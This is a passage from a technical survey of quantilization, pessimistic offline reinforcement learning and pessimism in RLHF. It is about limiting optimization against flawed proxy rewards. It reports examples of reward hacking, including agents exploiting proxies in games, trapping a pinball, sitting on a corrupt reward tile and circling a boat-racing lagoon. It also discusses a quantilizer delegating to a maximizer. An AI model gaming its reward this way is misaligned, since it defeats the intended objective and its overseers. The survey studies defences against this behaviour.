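Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal under a worst-case limit on expected cost. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden cost is non-negative and averages at most k under the reference distribution. The quantilizer then has the highest expected proxy score of all policies whose expected cost is at most k/q for every cost function that fits this description.

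Any acceptable policy must keep every probability ratio at or below 1/q. If it gave some option y a higher ratio, an adversary could put the whole cost on y, setting it to k/π₀(y), and the expected cost would exceed k/q. (If π₀(y) is zero, the adversary can make the cost arbitrarily large.) Given that cap, a policy gets the highest proxy score by filling the options with the best proxy scores up to the cap, one after another, until the probability runs out, which is quantilization. Some quantilizer therefore also has the best guaranteed true value, which is why the rule has a minimax interpretation.

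The theorem does not guarantee that a quantilizer achieves the highest true value in any particular case. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gave the good answer would be worth 0.8, more than any quantilizer achieves. That policy does not qualify as safe under the theorem at q = 0.1, because it makes the good answer 11 times as likely and the designer has no grounds for assuming it is harmless. Someone who knows more about where the errors lie can do better than a quantilizer.

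Some methods that look similar to quantilization lack its bound on cost. Carey points out that many algorithms combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two objectives. If such an algorithm settles on a single action from a continuum, that action has a reference probability of zero, so there is no bound on its cost.

### The three-answer example

The flawed answer ranks first by proxy score, the good one second and the ordinary one third. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer keeps only the flawed and good answers, and picks the flawed one with probability 0.1 and the good one with probability 0.9. In the last column of the table, the flawed answer's true value is −20 instead of 0, as if it were dangerous medical advice.

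| q | Chance of a flawed answer | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Mean true value if flawed = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.564 | 0.544 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.720 | −1.280 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.640 | −3.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | −20 |

In the original version, q = 0.1 is the best setting and beats best-of-14, which reaches 0.626. Lowering q to 0.05 raises the proxy score slightly but reduces the true value. Demski and Garrabrant warn that performance seems to improve as the designer lowers q, until a failure that may be sudden.

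When the flawed answer is worth −20, any optimization makes things worse, so the best choice is q = 1. The cost theorem still holds, but an average overestimate that is tolerable on the reference distribution may be too large when multiplied by ten. Here it rises exactly tenfold, from 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 on the reference distribution to 2.1 at q = 0.1.

A designer who knew the average cost k could have worked this out from the proxy scores and frequencies alone. The guaranteed true value is 0.820 − 10k at q = 0.1 and 0.532 − k at q = 1, and the two are equal at k = 0.032. For k between 0.002 and 0.032, q = 0.1 has the highest guarantee of any q. For larger k, q = 1 is best, which means not optimizing. In general, the designer gets the highest guarantee by adding options from the top as long as the next one's proxy score exceeds the value guaranteed so far. The best q depends on k, which has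 to come from audits of the reference distribution.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so it satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Unlike the quantilizer, it has no sharp cutoff. Suppose the scores have no ties, and let u be the share of reference answers that score higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N(1 − u)^(N−1), which is N for the highest-scoring answers and falls smoothly as u increases. For large N, about 63 percent of the selected answers come from the top 1/N of the reference distribution, whereas the quantilizer takes all of its answers from there.

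By Taylor's theorem, best-of-N therefore can't have a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer with the same worst-case bound. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 gives a flawed answer 9.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the quantilizer with q = 0.1. It also gives an ordinary answer 35 percent of the time, when all ten draws are ordinary. Its true value averages 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the quantilizer.

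A closer approximation draws M answers, ranks them, and returns one of the top m at random. The chance of returning a given answer y is at most the expected number of copies of y in the batch, M × π₀(y), divided by m. The ratio of that chance to π₀(y) therefore never exceeds M/m, so the cost bound holds exactly for q = m/M, even if nobody computes the true cutoff. Picking from the top 10 of 100 draws takes more computation than best-of-10, but it avoids most of the ordinary answers.

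Recent work on robots suggests that some softening of this kind can help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidates, N, grew, the selected ones increasingly had predicted scores that were too high. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and chose among the candidates at random, with a parameter β controlling how strongly the choice favored higher scores. This is a gradual version of picking from the top few. The unsteered policy completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely, and the better settings improved on that by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared at β = 0.5, which is close to a uniform choice.

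### Decisions in sequence

So far the program has made a single choice. An agent that makes many choices could quantilize each one separately, but after T steps the probability of a sequence of actions can be (1/q)^T times its reference probability. Suppose some harm occurs only when a chatbot gives three flawed answers in a row, which has a one in a million chance under the reference distribution. If the chatbot quantilizes each answer with q = 0.1, the chance can rise to one in a thousand.

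The alternative is to treat a whole plan as one option and quantilize once. This restores the bound of 1/q but leaves very little optimization for each step. For example, if 100 decisions have independent, normally distributed proxy scores with standard deviation 1, quantilizing each decision with q = 0.1 raises its average score by 1.75. Quantilizing the whole sequence with the same q raises the average total by 17.5, which is only 0.175 per decision. Taylor acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

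There is a way out if the costs of different steps simply add up and each depends only on the current choice. The total cost is then at most 1/q times the reference total, even when the agent quantilizes every step. Quantilal control extends this idea to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet next. It assumes that each state of the environment carries a hidden penalty of zero or more, and that the average penalty under a reference policy is at most 1. Let Z(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. A *quantilal* policy maximizes

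(average proxy reward) − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)),

where η sets how much the hidden penalty matters. The second term is the worst case, in which the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent has made most overrepresented. Since the ratio compares time spent in states and not the probabilities of whole histories, it need not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an exact solution takes only polynomial time when the agent discounts the future geometrically, so computing the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning in a known environment. The weak point is the assumption that penalties attach to individual states. The bound doesn't cover harm from a combination of individually harmless states unless the description of each state includes the relevant history.

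In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) apply quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some "corrupt" states, such as a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most m of the n states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common enough that, for any threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more.

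Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Here the reference distribution is a uniform choice of state, and a score threshold takes the place of a fixed fraction. At least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold and at most m of those are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − m/((1 − δ)n)].

The guaranteed reward per step is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/n), where it equals (1 − √(m/n))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with a perfectly informed one. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose almost everything, because it may settle on a corrupt state.

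How well quantilization works depends heavily on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. An agent that chooses randomly among high-scoring actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses randomly among high-scoring states ends up there half the time. Sampling among whole policies can fail in the same way, since many different policies may collect their reward from a single corrupt state. The general version of their agent therefore looks for policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues say it is unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy.

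They also tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard RL method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of about 0.01, whether there was one goal tile or four. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the expected ⅘ × 0.9 = 0.72. With one goal tile, the expected average is 0.45, but the agent averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the threshold can't explain that spread. Something in the agent's learning or exploration must have departed from the rule. Individual runs also varied widely, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

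### Tests on demonstrations

Carey tested quantilization on human demonstrations of three games, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must stay up and move forward, and the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true objective subtracts a penalty for doing so.

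Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an RL agent that maximized the proxy. The RL agent exploited the proxy in all three games. In Hopper, for example, it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers got a higher true score than the RL agent every time.

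The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation, clearly beating it only in Hopper with q = 0.01, a setting that kept about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations. Larger values of q brought no substantial gain in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey overstates these results by writing in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

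The results don't follow the theory closely either. Video Pinball was the only game in which the hidden reward had an upper limit, so it was the only one with a guarantee. Hopper had no guarantee, but forward lean correlated with good performance among the human demonstrations, so selecting for it picked out better players. The networks also only approximate the behavior they imitate, and the theorem doesn't cover their errors. The experiment is small, with five training runs per setting. It mainly supports the modest conclusion that filtering demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, and that filtering helps when the proxy distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones.

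### Objections and replies

**The reference distribution may be unsafe.** A quantilizer's cost bound is relative to the expected cost of its reference distribution, so the quantilizer can be dangerous if the reference is. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. The usual suggestion is human behavior, but a model that imitates people may do things they never would. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make those actions up to 100 times as likely.

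Quantilization lets people bound the risk from an optimized system by first studying the reference, an ordinary system that is easier to assess. If the reference causes some harm with probability r, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most r/q. This helps with moderate harms, but for severe ones the required reference rate can be too low to confirm by testing. For example, guaranteeing that the probability of a disaster stays below one in a million at q = 0.01 requires a reference rate below one in a hundred million.

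**Harms may have no limit.** The theorem holds for any finite average cost, however large the worst single cost. But ordinary actions sometimes have enormous unforeseen consequences, and then the average cost of the reference actions may be huge or impossible to estimate. MIRI lists a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A designer who suspects a large hidden cost can only raise q, up to the point of not optimizing at all, as in the example with −20.

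A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q applies only about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. Critics argue that it is therefore equivalent to a perfect optimizer that may only output very short plans, an idea that safety researchers had already judged inadequate. One can find a plan in the top 2^(−n) by searching a pseudo-random list of about 2^n plans, and specifying its position in the list takes roughly n bits. Conversely, if short plans have high probability under the reference distribution, the best n-bit plan makes up a large enough share of that distribution for a quantilizer with q of about 2^(−n) to do at least as well.

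The equivalence concerns proxy scores, and its second half depends on a reference distribution that favors short descriptions. Under such a distribution, "start a program that maximizes the proxy" is a short and fairly likely plan, but it may be very rare under a distribution of what people normally do. Selecting among 2^n draws from a trusted source is best-of-N, which keeps the cost bound. So the safety of the result depends on the distribution sampled, and the number of bits measures only how much selection takes place.

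A quantilizer that builds a successor or rewrites its own code has, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm", and handing the task to a maximizer would often score very well. MIRI's answer is that delegating to a maximizer is itself an action, so if it is rare under the reference distribution, it stays rare, at no more than 1/q times its reference probability. This bound gives more protection when the program imitates doctors than when it imitates software engineers, who write optimizers as part of their job. It also covers only one decision, and an agent that quantilizes many decisions separately has many chances to delegate.

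Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses quantilizers as a way to limit how strongly an agent optimizes. It predicts that they would perform significantly worse, because the rule restricts the agent's planning and execution uniformly, and that the safety benefit probably would not justify the loss. The paper does not measure this loss, and notes that most designs of this type remain untested in frontier systems. A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling and filtering single answers is straightforward, but an agent that carries out long tasks would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

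The theory gives some support to DeepMind's view, because the cap of 1/q applies to good options as well as bad ones. If only one reference plan in a million solves a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it on each attempt. Performance suffers little when good solutions are fairly common and the proxy can pick them out. In the boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, a program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring only about 20 percent higher than a winning run. They suggest that a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning strategies by giving up only about that much of the score.

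## Pessimistic confidence bounds in offline reinforcement learning

A quantilizer applies the same cap to every option, however much evidence there is that the option is good. Someone with a log of measured results can instead trust an estimate more when more measurements support it. *Pessimism* means scoring each option by a lower confidence bound, which is its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty, and choosing the option with the highest bound.

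### A single choice

Suppose a log records N past actions and their rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Action a appears n(a) times, with an average reward of r̂(a). Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze the rule that picks the action with the highest value of

r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2n(a))).

Here A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that the bounds fail. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of bounded random draws differs from its mean by more than a given amount. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true value r(a) is within b(a) of its estimate.

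When that holds, a short argument limits the regret. Let a* be the best action and â the one that the rule picks. Then

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(â) − b(â)] ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] ≤ 2b(a*).

The first inequality holds because â is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â. The third holds because the estimate for a* is too low by at most b(a*). The only uncertainty term in the result is the one for the best action. Barely tried actions with inflated averages affect the bound only through the logarithm of A, even if the log includes many of them. The same argument works with any other action in place of a*, so the rule does nearly as well as every action that the log covers well.

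Picking the highest average has no such protection. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always pays 0.5, while each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If 20 inferior actions appear once each, there is a 99.7 percent chance that at least one of them paid 1 and has the highest average. Picking the highest lower bound avoids this mistake if the best action appears 1,000 times, because its lower bound at δ = 0.05 is then 0.44, while the bound for an action that paid 1 on its only trial is −0.83. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that for any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the highest-average rule has an expected regret of almost 0.3, even though the best action makes up over 90 percent of the log.

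### Data on one good policy

Many earlier guarantees for offline RL required the log to cover whatever any policy might do, but the pessimistic guarantee needs data on only one good policy. For a single choice, the policy that always picks the best action a* has coverage C* equal to one divided by the share of a* in the log. Since a* then appears about N/C* times, the regret bound is of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor. If C* is 2 or more, no method has a better worst-case rate, apart from that factor.

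When the best action makes up more than half of the log, simple imitation is better. Suppose its share is two thirds and there are 100 records. Picking the most common action then has an expected regret of at most 0.003, while √(C*/N) is 0.12. Imitation works only if the designer knows that the majority action is the best one, though. A very large penalty turns the pessimistic rule into imitation, and a penalty of zero makes it pick the action with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty is optimal for both kinds of log. However, when the choice depends on a context that can take two or more values, one pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate for every C*, again up to logarithmic factors.

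### Planning over several steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. An episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The program starts at the last step and works backward. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state s and action a, estimate from the log the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
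2. Subtract an uncertainty term Γ_h(s, a).
3. Clip the result to the possible range, from 0 to H − h + 1.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value for use at step h − 1.

The uncertainty term has to be at least as large as the error of the estimate in the first line, for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. When it is, the regret compared with the optimal policy is at most

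2 × Σ_h E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where E* is the average over the paths that the optimal policy takes. As in the one-step case, uncertainty elsewhere doesn't count.

To see why, let ι_h(s, a) be the amount by which the program's value for an action falls short of the correct one, taking the recorded values at the next step as given. A negative ι means an overestimate. Because the program always chooses the action with the highest value,

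regret ≤ Σ_h E*[ι_h] − Σ_h Ê[ι_h],

where Ê is the average over the learned policy's own paths. Without a penalty, the second sum is dangerous. The learned policy goes where values are too high, so ι is negative there and subtracting it adds to the regret. This is the optimizer's curse again, and Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation. Subtracting Γ makes every ι lie between 0 and 2Γ. The second sum can then only reduce the regret, so it drops out of the bound, and the first sum is at most twice the uncertainty along the optimal path.

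The paper also gives a formula for Γ in problems where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the log and β is a constant that the theory sets. If the log covers the optimal path well, regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of logged episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this by more than factors that depend on d and H.

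A penalty based only on counts can be much larger than necessary. The simplest version is proportional to H/√n, where H is the horizon and n is the count, as if the reward plus the next state's value always varied by as much as H. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of the theory, recommends replacing H with the estimated standard deviation of that sum. With a horizon of 100 steps and a standard deviation of 5, the main part of the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 20.

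Under the theory, whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially. But the recorded rewards and next states must come from the same process that the policy will face, a condition that Jin and colleagues call compliance. When a flawed answer fools human raters, their ratings do not meet this condition because they differ from the true reward.

### Labels in the three-answer example

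Suppose the chatbot's designer collects human labels for 100 random answers and gets exactly the expected mix of 90 ordinary, 9 good and 1 flawed. Raters correctly score the ordinary answers 0.5 and the good ones 0.8, but the flawed answer fools its rater, who scores it 1.0. The designer then subtracts a penalty of c/√n from the score for each kind of answer, where n is the number of labels for that kind.

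| c | Ordinary (90 labels) | Good (9 labels) | Flawed (1 label) | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Flawed | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Flawed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.00 | Good | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.50 | Ordinary | 0.5 |

The pessimistic rule ranks the good answer above the flawed one when 0.8 − c/3 exceeds 1 − c, that is, when c is above 0.30. It ranks the good answer above the ordinary one when c is below about 1.32. Between those values the rule achieves 0.8, compared with 0.72 for the best quantilizer. The improvement depends on a stronger assumption, that nine labels of 0.8 are evidence that the good answer really is good. A quantilizer, by contrast, protects against a hidden cost on any answer.

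Hoeffding's inequality with three answers and 95 percent confidence gives c = 1.55. With 100 labels, this value makes the textbook rule too cautious, so it picks the ordinary answer. It would switch to the good answer with about 140 labels in the same proportions.

Now suppose the designer collects 10,000 labels, and the flawed answers keep fooling the raters. There are 9,000 ordinary, 900 good and 100 flawed answers, and with c = 1 the lower bounds are 0.49, 0.77 and 0.90, so the flawed answer is chosen. Its penalty was large earlier because it had only one label, and is small now that it has a hundred, even though they all repeat the same mistake. More data first improves the choice, then makes it worse once the flawed answer takes over, which happens at about 1,100 labels with c = 1 and about 2,700 with the 95 percent setting.

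The penalty covers random error but not systematic error. To cover both, it would need an allowance for bias that doesn't shrink as more labels are collected. The allowance would also have to be larger for flawed answers than for good ones, since a uniform allowance wouldn't change the ranking. The labels contain no information about how large the allowance should be, and pessimism about reward models has the same problem.

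### Conservative Q-learning

In most practical problems, counting is useless because nearly every state in the log occurs only once. Practical methods replace the count with something a neural network can compute. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces CQL, which adds a term to the usual error for fitting value estimates. The term pushes down the values of actions the current policy favors and pushes up the values of logged actions. A parameter α sets its strength.

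If the value estimates can take any form, one can solve for the effect exactly. Each update lowers the value of an action by

α × [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy behind the log. Actions that the policy picks less often than the log did have their values raised, so CQL doesn't underestimate every action. But averaged over the policy's own choices, the reduction is α × (C − 1), where C is the policy's coverage in that state. This is α times the chi-squared divergence, and over several steps the reductions add up along the policy's path. With a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is therefore a lower bound on its true value.

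The α required for this lower bound falls as the log grows, but the penalty depends on proportions, not counts, so a designer who keeps α fixed keeps the same protection however many labels are collected. In the three-answer example with α = 0.016, the policy with the highest penalized value gives a good answer 84 percent of the time and a flawed one 16 percent, whether there are 100 labels or 10,000. Its true value is 0.675. A fixed α thus gives some protection against systematic errors on rare answers, which the count-based penalty loses as labels accumulate. But it also keeps the policy near the log when plenty of reliable evidence supports leaving it.

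Experiments have shown this drawback. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behavior in simulated walking and running tasks, and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random behavior rose. In the original CQL experiments, however, Kumar and colleagues often obtained two to five times the return of earlier methods, and on several sets of human demonstrations CQL was the only method that beat simply imitating the data.

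### Penalizing an uncertain model

The program can also learn a model of the environment from the log and train the policy in that model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward at every simulated step, where u is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting the next state. The proof uses the fact that the return in the model minus the true return equals the sum, along the simulated path, of the errors in the expected value of the next state. If the penalty is at least as large as the error at each step, maximizing the penalized return maximizes a lower bound on the true return.

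Because the penalty depends on the model's error, not on distance from the logged data, the policy can try new actions wherever the model predicts well. It can also take a few risky steps if the reward outweighs the penalty.

The theoretical λ is very large, though. For rewards of size at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the model's predicted probabilities cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. Nobody has a guaranteed upper bound u on a neural network's error, either. Yu and colleagues use a heuristic instead, the variance that the learned models predict, so the guarantee doesn't cover the program they ran. Similar heuristics measure how much several models disagree, so they miss any error that all the models share.

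### Falling back on the logged policy

Hospitals and factories already have a policy in use, and their first concern is to avoid making things worse. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) formalizes this goal by requiring that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy's value be no more than ζ below that of the current, logged policy. This is a weaker target than low regret, which compares the new policy with the best possible one.

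*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced the standard method, SPIBB. In each state, any action that appears in the data fewer times than a threshold set by the designer keeps its old probability. The program gives the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. A variant lets the program lower the probability of rarely tried actions but not raise it. The variant did better in experiments, but the safety proof covers only the first version.

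In the three-answer example with 100 labels and a threshold of 5, the flawed answer keeps its 1 percent probability and the good answer gets the other 99 percent, for a true value of 0.792. With a threshold of 10, the good answer is one label short, so the policy doesn't change and its true value stays at 0.522. With 10,000 labels, all three answers meet either threshold, and the policy always gives the flawed one. SPIBB relies on counts, so it fails on systematic error just as the lower confidence bound does.

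*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments. The formal guarantee needs far more data per action, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. Even for a single decision with three possible answers, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 960 labels per answer to put all three estimates within 0.05 of the truth with 95 percent confidence. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that existing guarantees of this type mostly cover problems small enough to write out as a table.

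### How the methods compare now

Offline RL researchers usually tune their methods by running many trained policies in the real environment and reporting the best, so they measure the true objective, often without saying how many times. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote ten methods in a common style and counted every trial episode used for tuning. They kept each method's range of settings the same across all nine datasets.

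No method won everywhere. The two most reliable were ReBRAC, which penalizes departures from the logged actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values without evaluating any action outside the log. On every task other than simulated walking and running, MOPO and two related model-based methods did badly, never ranking above sixth or beating plain imitation. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their combined algorithm because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". Some of MOPO's weakness comes from parts of the algorithm other than its penalty. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the result beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

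CQL did better in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared methods at their default settings. It was generally on a par with IQL and clearly ahead in two environments, while TD3+BC, a simple method that adds an imitation term to a standard RL algorithm, generally came last. But TD3+BC was the strongest existing method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), beating methods including CQL and two model-based ones. That paper used tasks modeled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays and limited data. The ranking evidently depends on the task, and simple methods that stay close to the logged data remain hard to beat.

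A warehouse application shows why estimated values are not enough for choosing a policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026), the value of CQL's policies, estimated from the log, was 23 percent above the baseline, compared with about 10 percent for two methods that stay closer to the logged actions. Yet CQL's immediate reward averaged 114 percent below the baseline, with changes ranging from −226 to +17 percent across five training runs. The other two methods stayed within 3 percent of the baseline on average. A policy can sacrifice immediate reward for later gains, so the two measures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a designer who used the estimate alone would have chosen CQL, which had by far the worst average immediate reward.

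Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ask whether a penalty is needed. Their program trains a policy to maximize its average return across 100 learned models. It averages 80.1 on a standard set of 12 simulated walking and running datasets, where a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. CQL scores 61.6, MOPO 70.3 and the best penalized method 83.6. They then added a MOPO-style penalty to their program and varied its weight.

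| Penalty weight | 12 standard datasets | 9 datasets with narrower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Averages hide large differences between datasets. On one dataset of mediocre hopping behavior, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Even without the penalty, the program cuts off a simulated run as soon as the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. Two other settings were tuned separately for each dataset using true performance, so the results do not show that a designer with only a log could do without a penalty.

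### Is pessimism better than neutrality or optimism?

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenges the theoretical case for pessimism. It studies a single choice among several actions, each scored by r̂(a) + α/√n(a), where r̂(a) is the action's estimated reward and n(a) is the number of times it was tried. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is neutral and a positive α is optimistic. For any α in the range from a full lower confidence bound to a full upper one, the worst-case regret is of order 1/√n_min, up to a logarithmic factor, where n_min is the count of the least-tried action. No rule can improve on this order, so the pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules in this range are all minimax optimal up to that factor.

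This seems to contradict the example in which picking the highest average fails badly, but the two analyses consider the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix how often each action appears in the log and allow the best action to be the one with the least data, in which case no rule can reliably find it. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the log covers the best action well, and pessimism has an advantage on those problems.

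How well each rule works on a particular problem depends on which actions the log covers. Pessimism works well if at least one good action has plenty of data, while optimism works well if a good action exists and there is enough data on all the worse ones to rule them out. If the log contains only bad actions, pessimism leads to choosing one of them, and optimism leads to choosing an untried action, which is the better choice in that case.

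Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems where its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another minimax-optimal rule. In the proof's example, the ratio is enormous but the difference is too small to matter in practice, because the two actions' values differ so much that nearly any rule picks correctly. With 100 trials of each action, the neutral rule's regret is less than one in a trillion, and the other rule's is smaller still.

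If a random half of ten actions has plenty of data and the rest have almost none, pessimism also has a better regret bound than optimism with probability at least 0.996. These are only upper bounds, but simulations of the actual regret gave similar results. With two actions, pessimism and optimism were each best half the time, and as the number of actions grew, pessimism became the best of the three rules in nearly all cases.

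For the other result, Xiao and colleagues no longer count regret equally on all problems but divide it by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, even for someone who knows which action is best. Pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. For the neutral and optimistic rules, there are logs on which the ratio grows without limit relative to that quantity. The criterion amounts to requiring low regret whenever the log has good data on the best action, which is close to what the bound of 2b(a*) already guarantees. It justifies pessimism for those who expect their log to contain good behavior, such as the records of competent doctors, but not for someone with a log of random or poor behavior.

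Experiments only partly support this. Ni and colleagues describe a log that records only one of two actions, with an average reward of 0.5. A large enough penalty makes the program always choose the recorded action, even if the other has a much higher reward. Their own program tries the other action after deployment and keeps choosing it if its reward is higher. In tests on 33 datasets, that program was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality behavior, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behavior and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behavior and narrow coverage.

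## Pessimism in RLHF and best-of-N sampling

In RLHF, the reward model is trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, so optimizing a language model against it is another form of learning from logged data. Lower confidence bounds are harder to compute here for two reasons. Almost no answer occurs twice, so uncertainty can't be estimated from how often each answer appears. Annotators also report only which of two answers they prefer, which reveals differences in reward but not absolute levels.

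### Why the most likely reward model can fail

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works out how to apply pessimism to human comparisons. It assumes that the true reward r is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, preferring answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). The usual method is to choose the weights that make the observed comparisons most likely, then optimize the policy for the resulting rewards.

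Their counterexample has four answers. In concrete terms, suppose padding lowers an answer's reward by 1 and a citation raises it by 0.1. A plain answer is then worth 0, a plain one with a citation 0.1, a padded one −1, and a padded one with a citation −0.9. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the two padded answers and only one is between a padded answer and a plain one. There is a 27 percent chance that this single comparison favors padding. The most likely reward model then gives padding a positive weight, and the policy picks a padded answer, with a regret of at least 1. More comparisons between padded answers can't correct the mistake, so the expected regret stays above 0.26 however large n becomes. (The published theorem has a looser figure of 0.1.)

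The pessimistic version uses the set of all weights close to the most likely ones, allowing a wider range for features that the comparisons measured less well. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these weights and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, the weight on padding depends on one comparison, so the set includes strongly negative values and the padded answers score badly. The weight on citations depends on n − 1 comparisons. With enough of them, the rule picks the plain answer with a citation, even though no annotator compared that answer with anything. The log therefore has to cover the features of a good answer but need not include the answer itself.

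Comparisons show only differences in reward, so the lower bound has to apply to the difference from some baseline. A poor baseline can make the uncertainty arbitrarily large even when the data clearly show which answer is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline.

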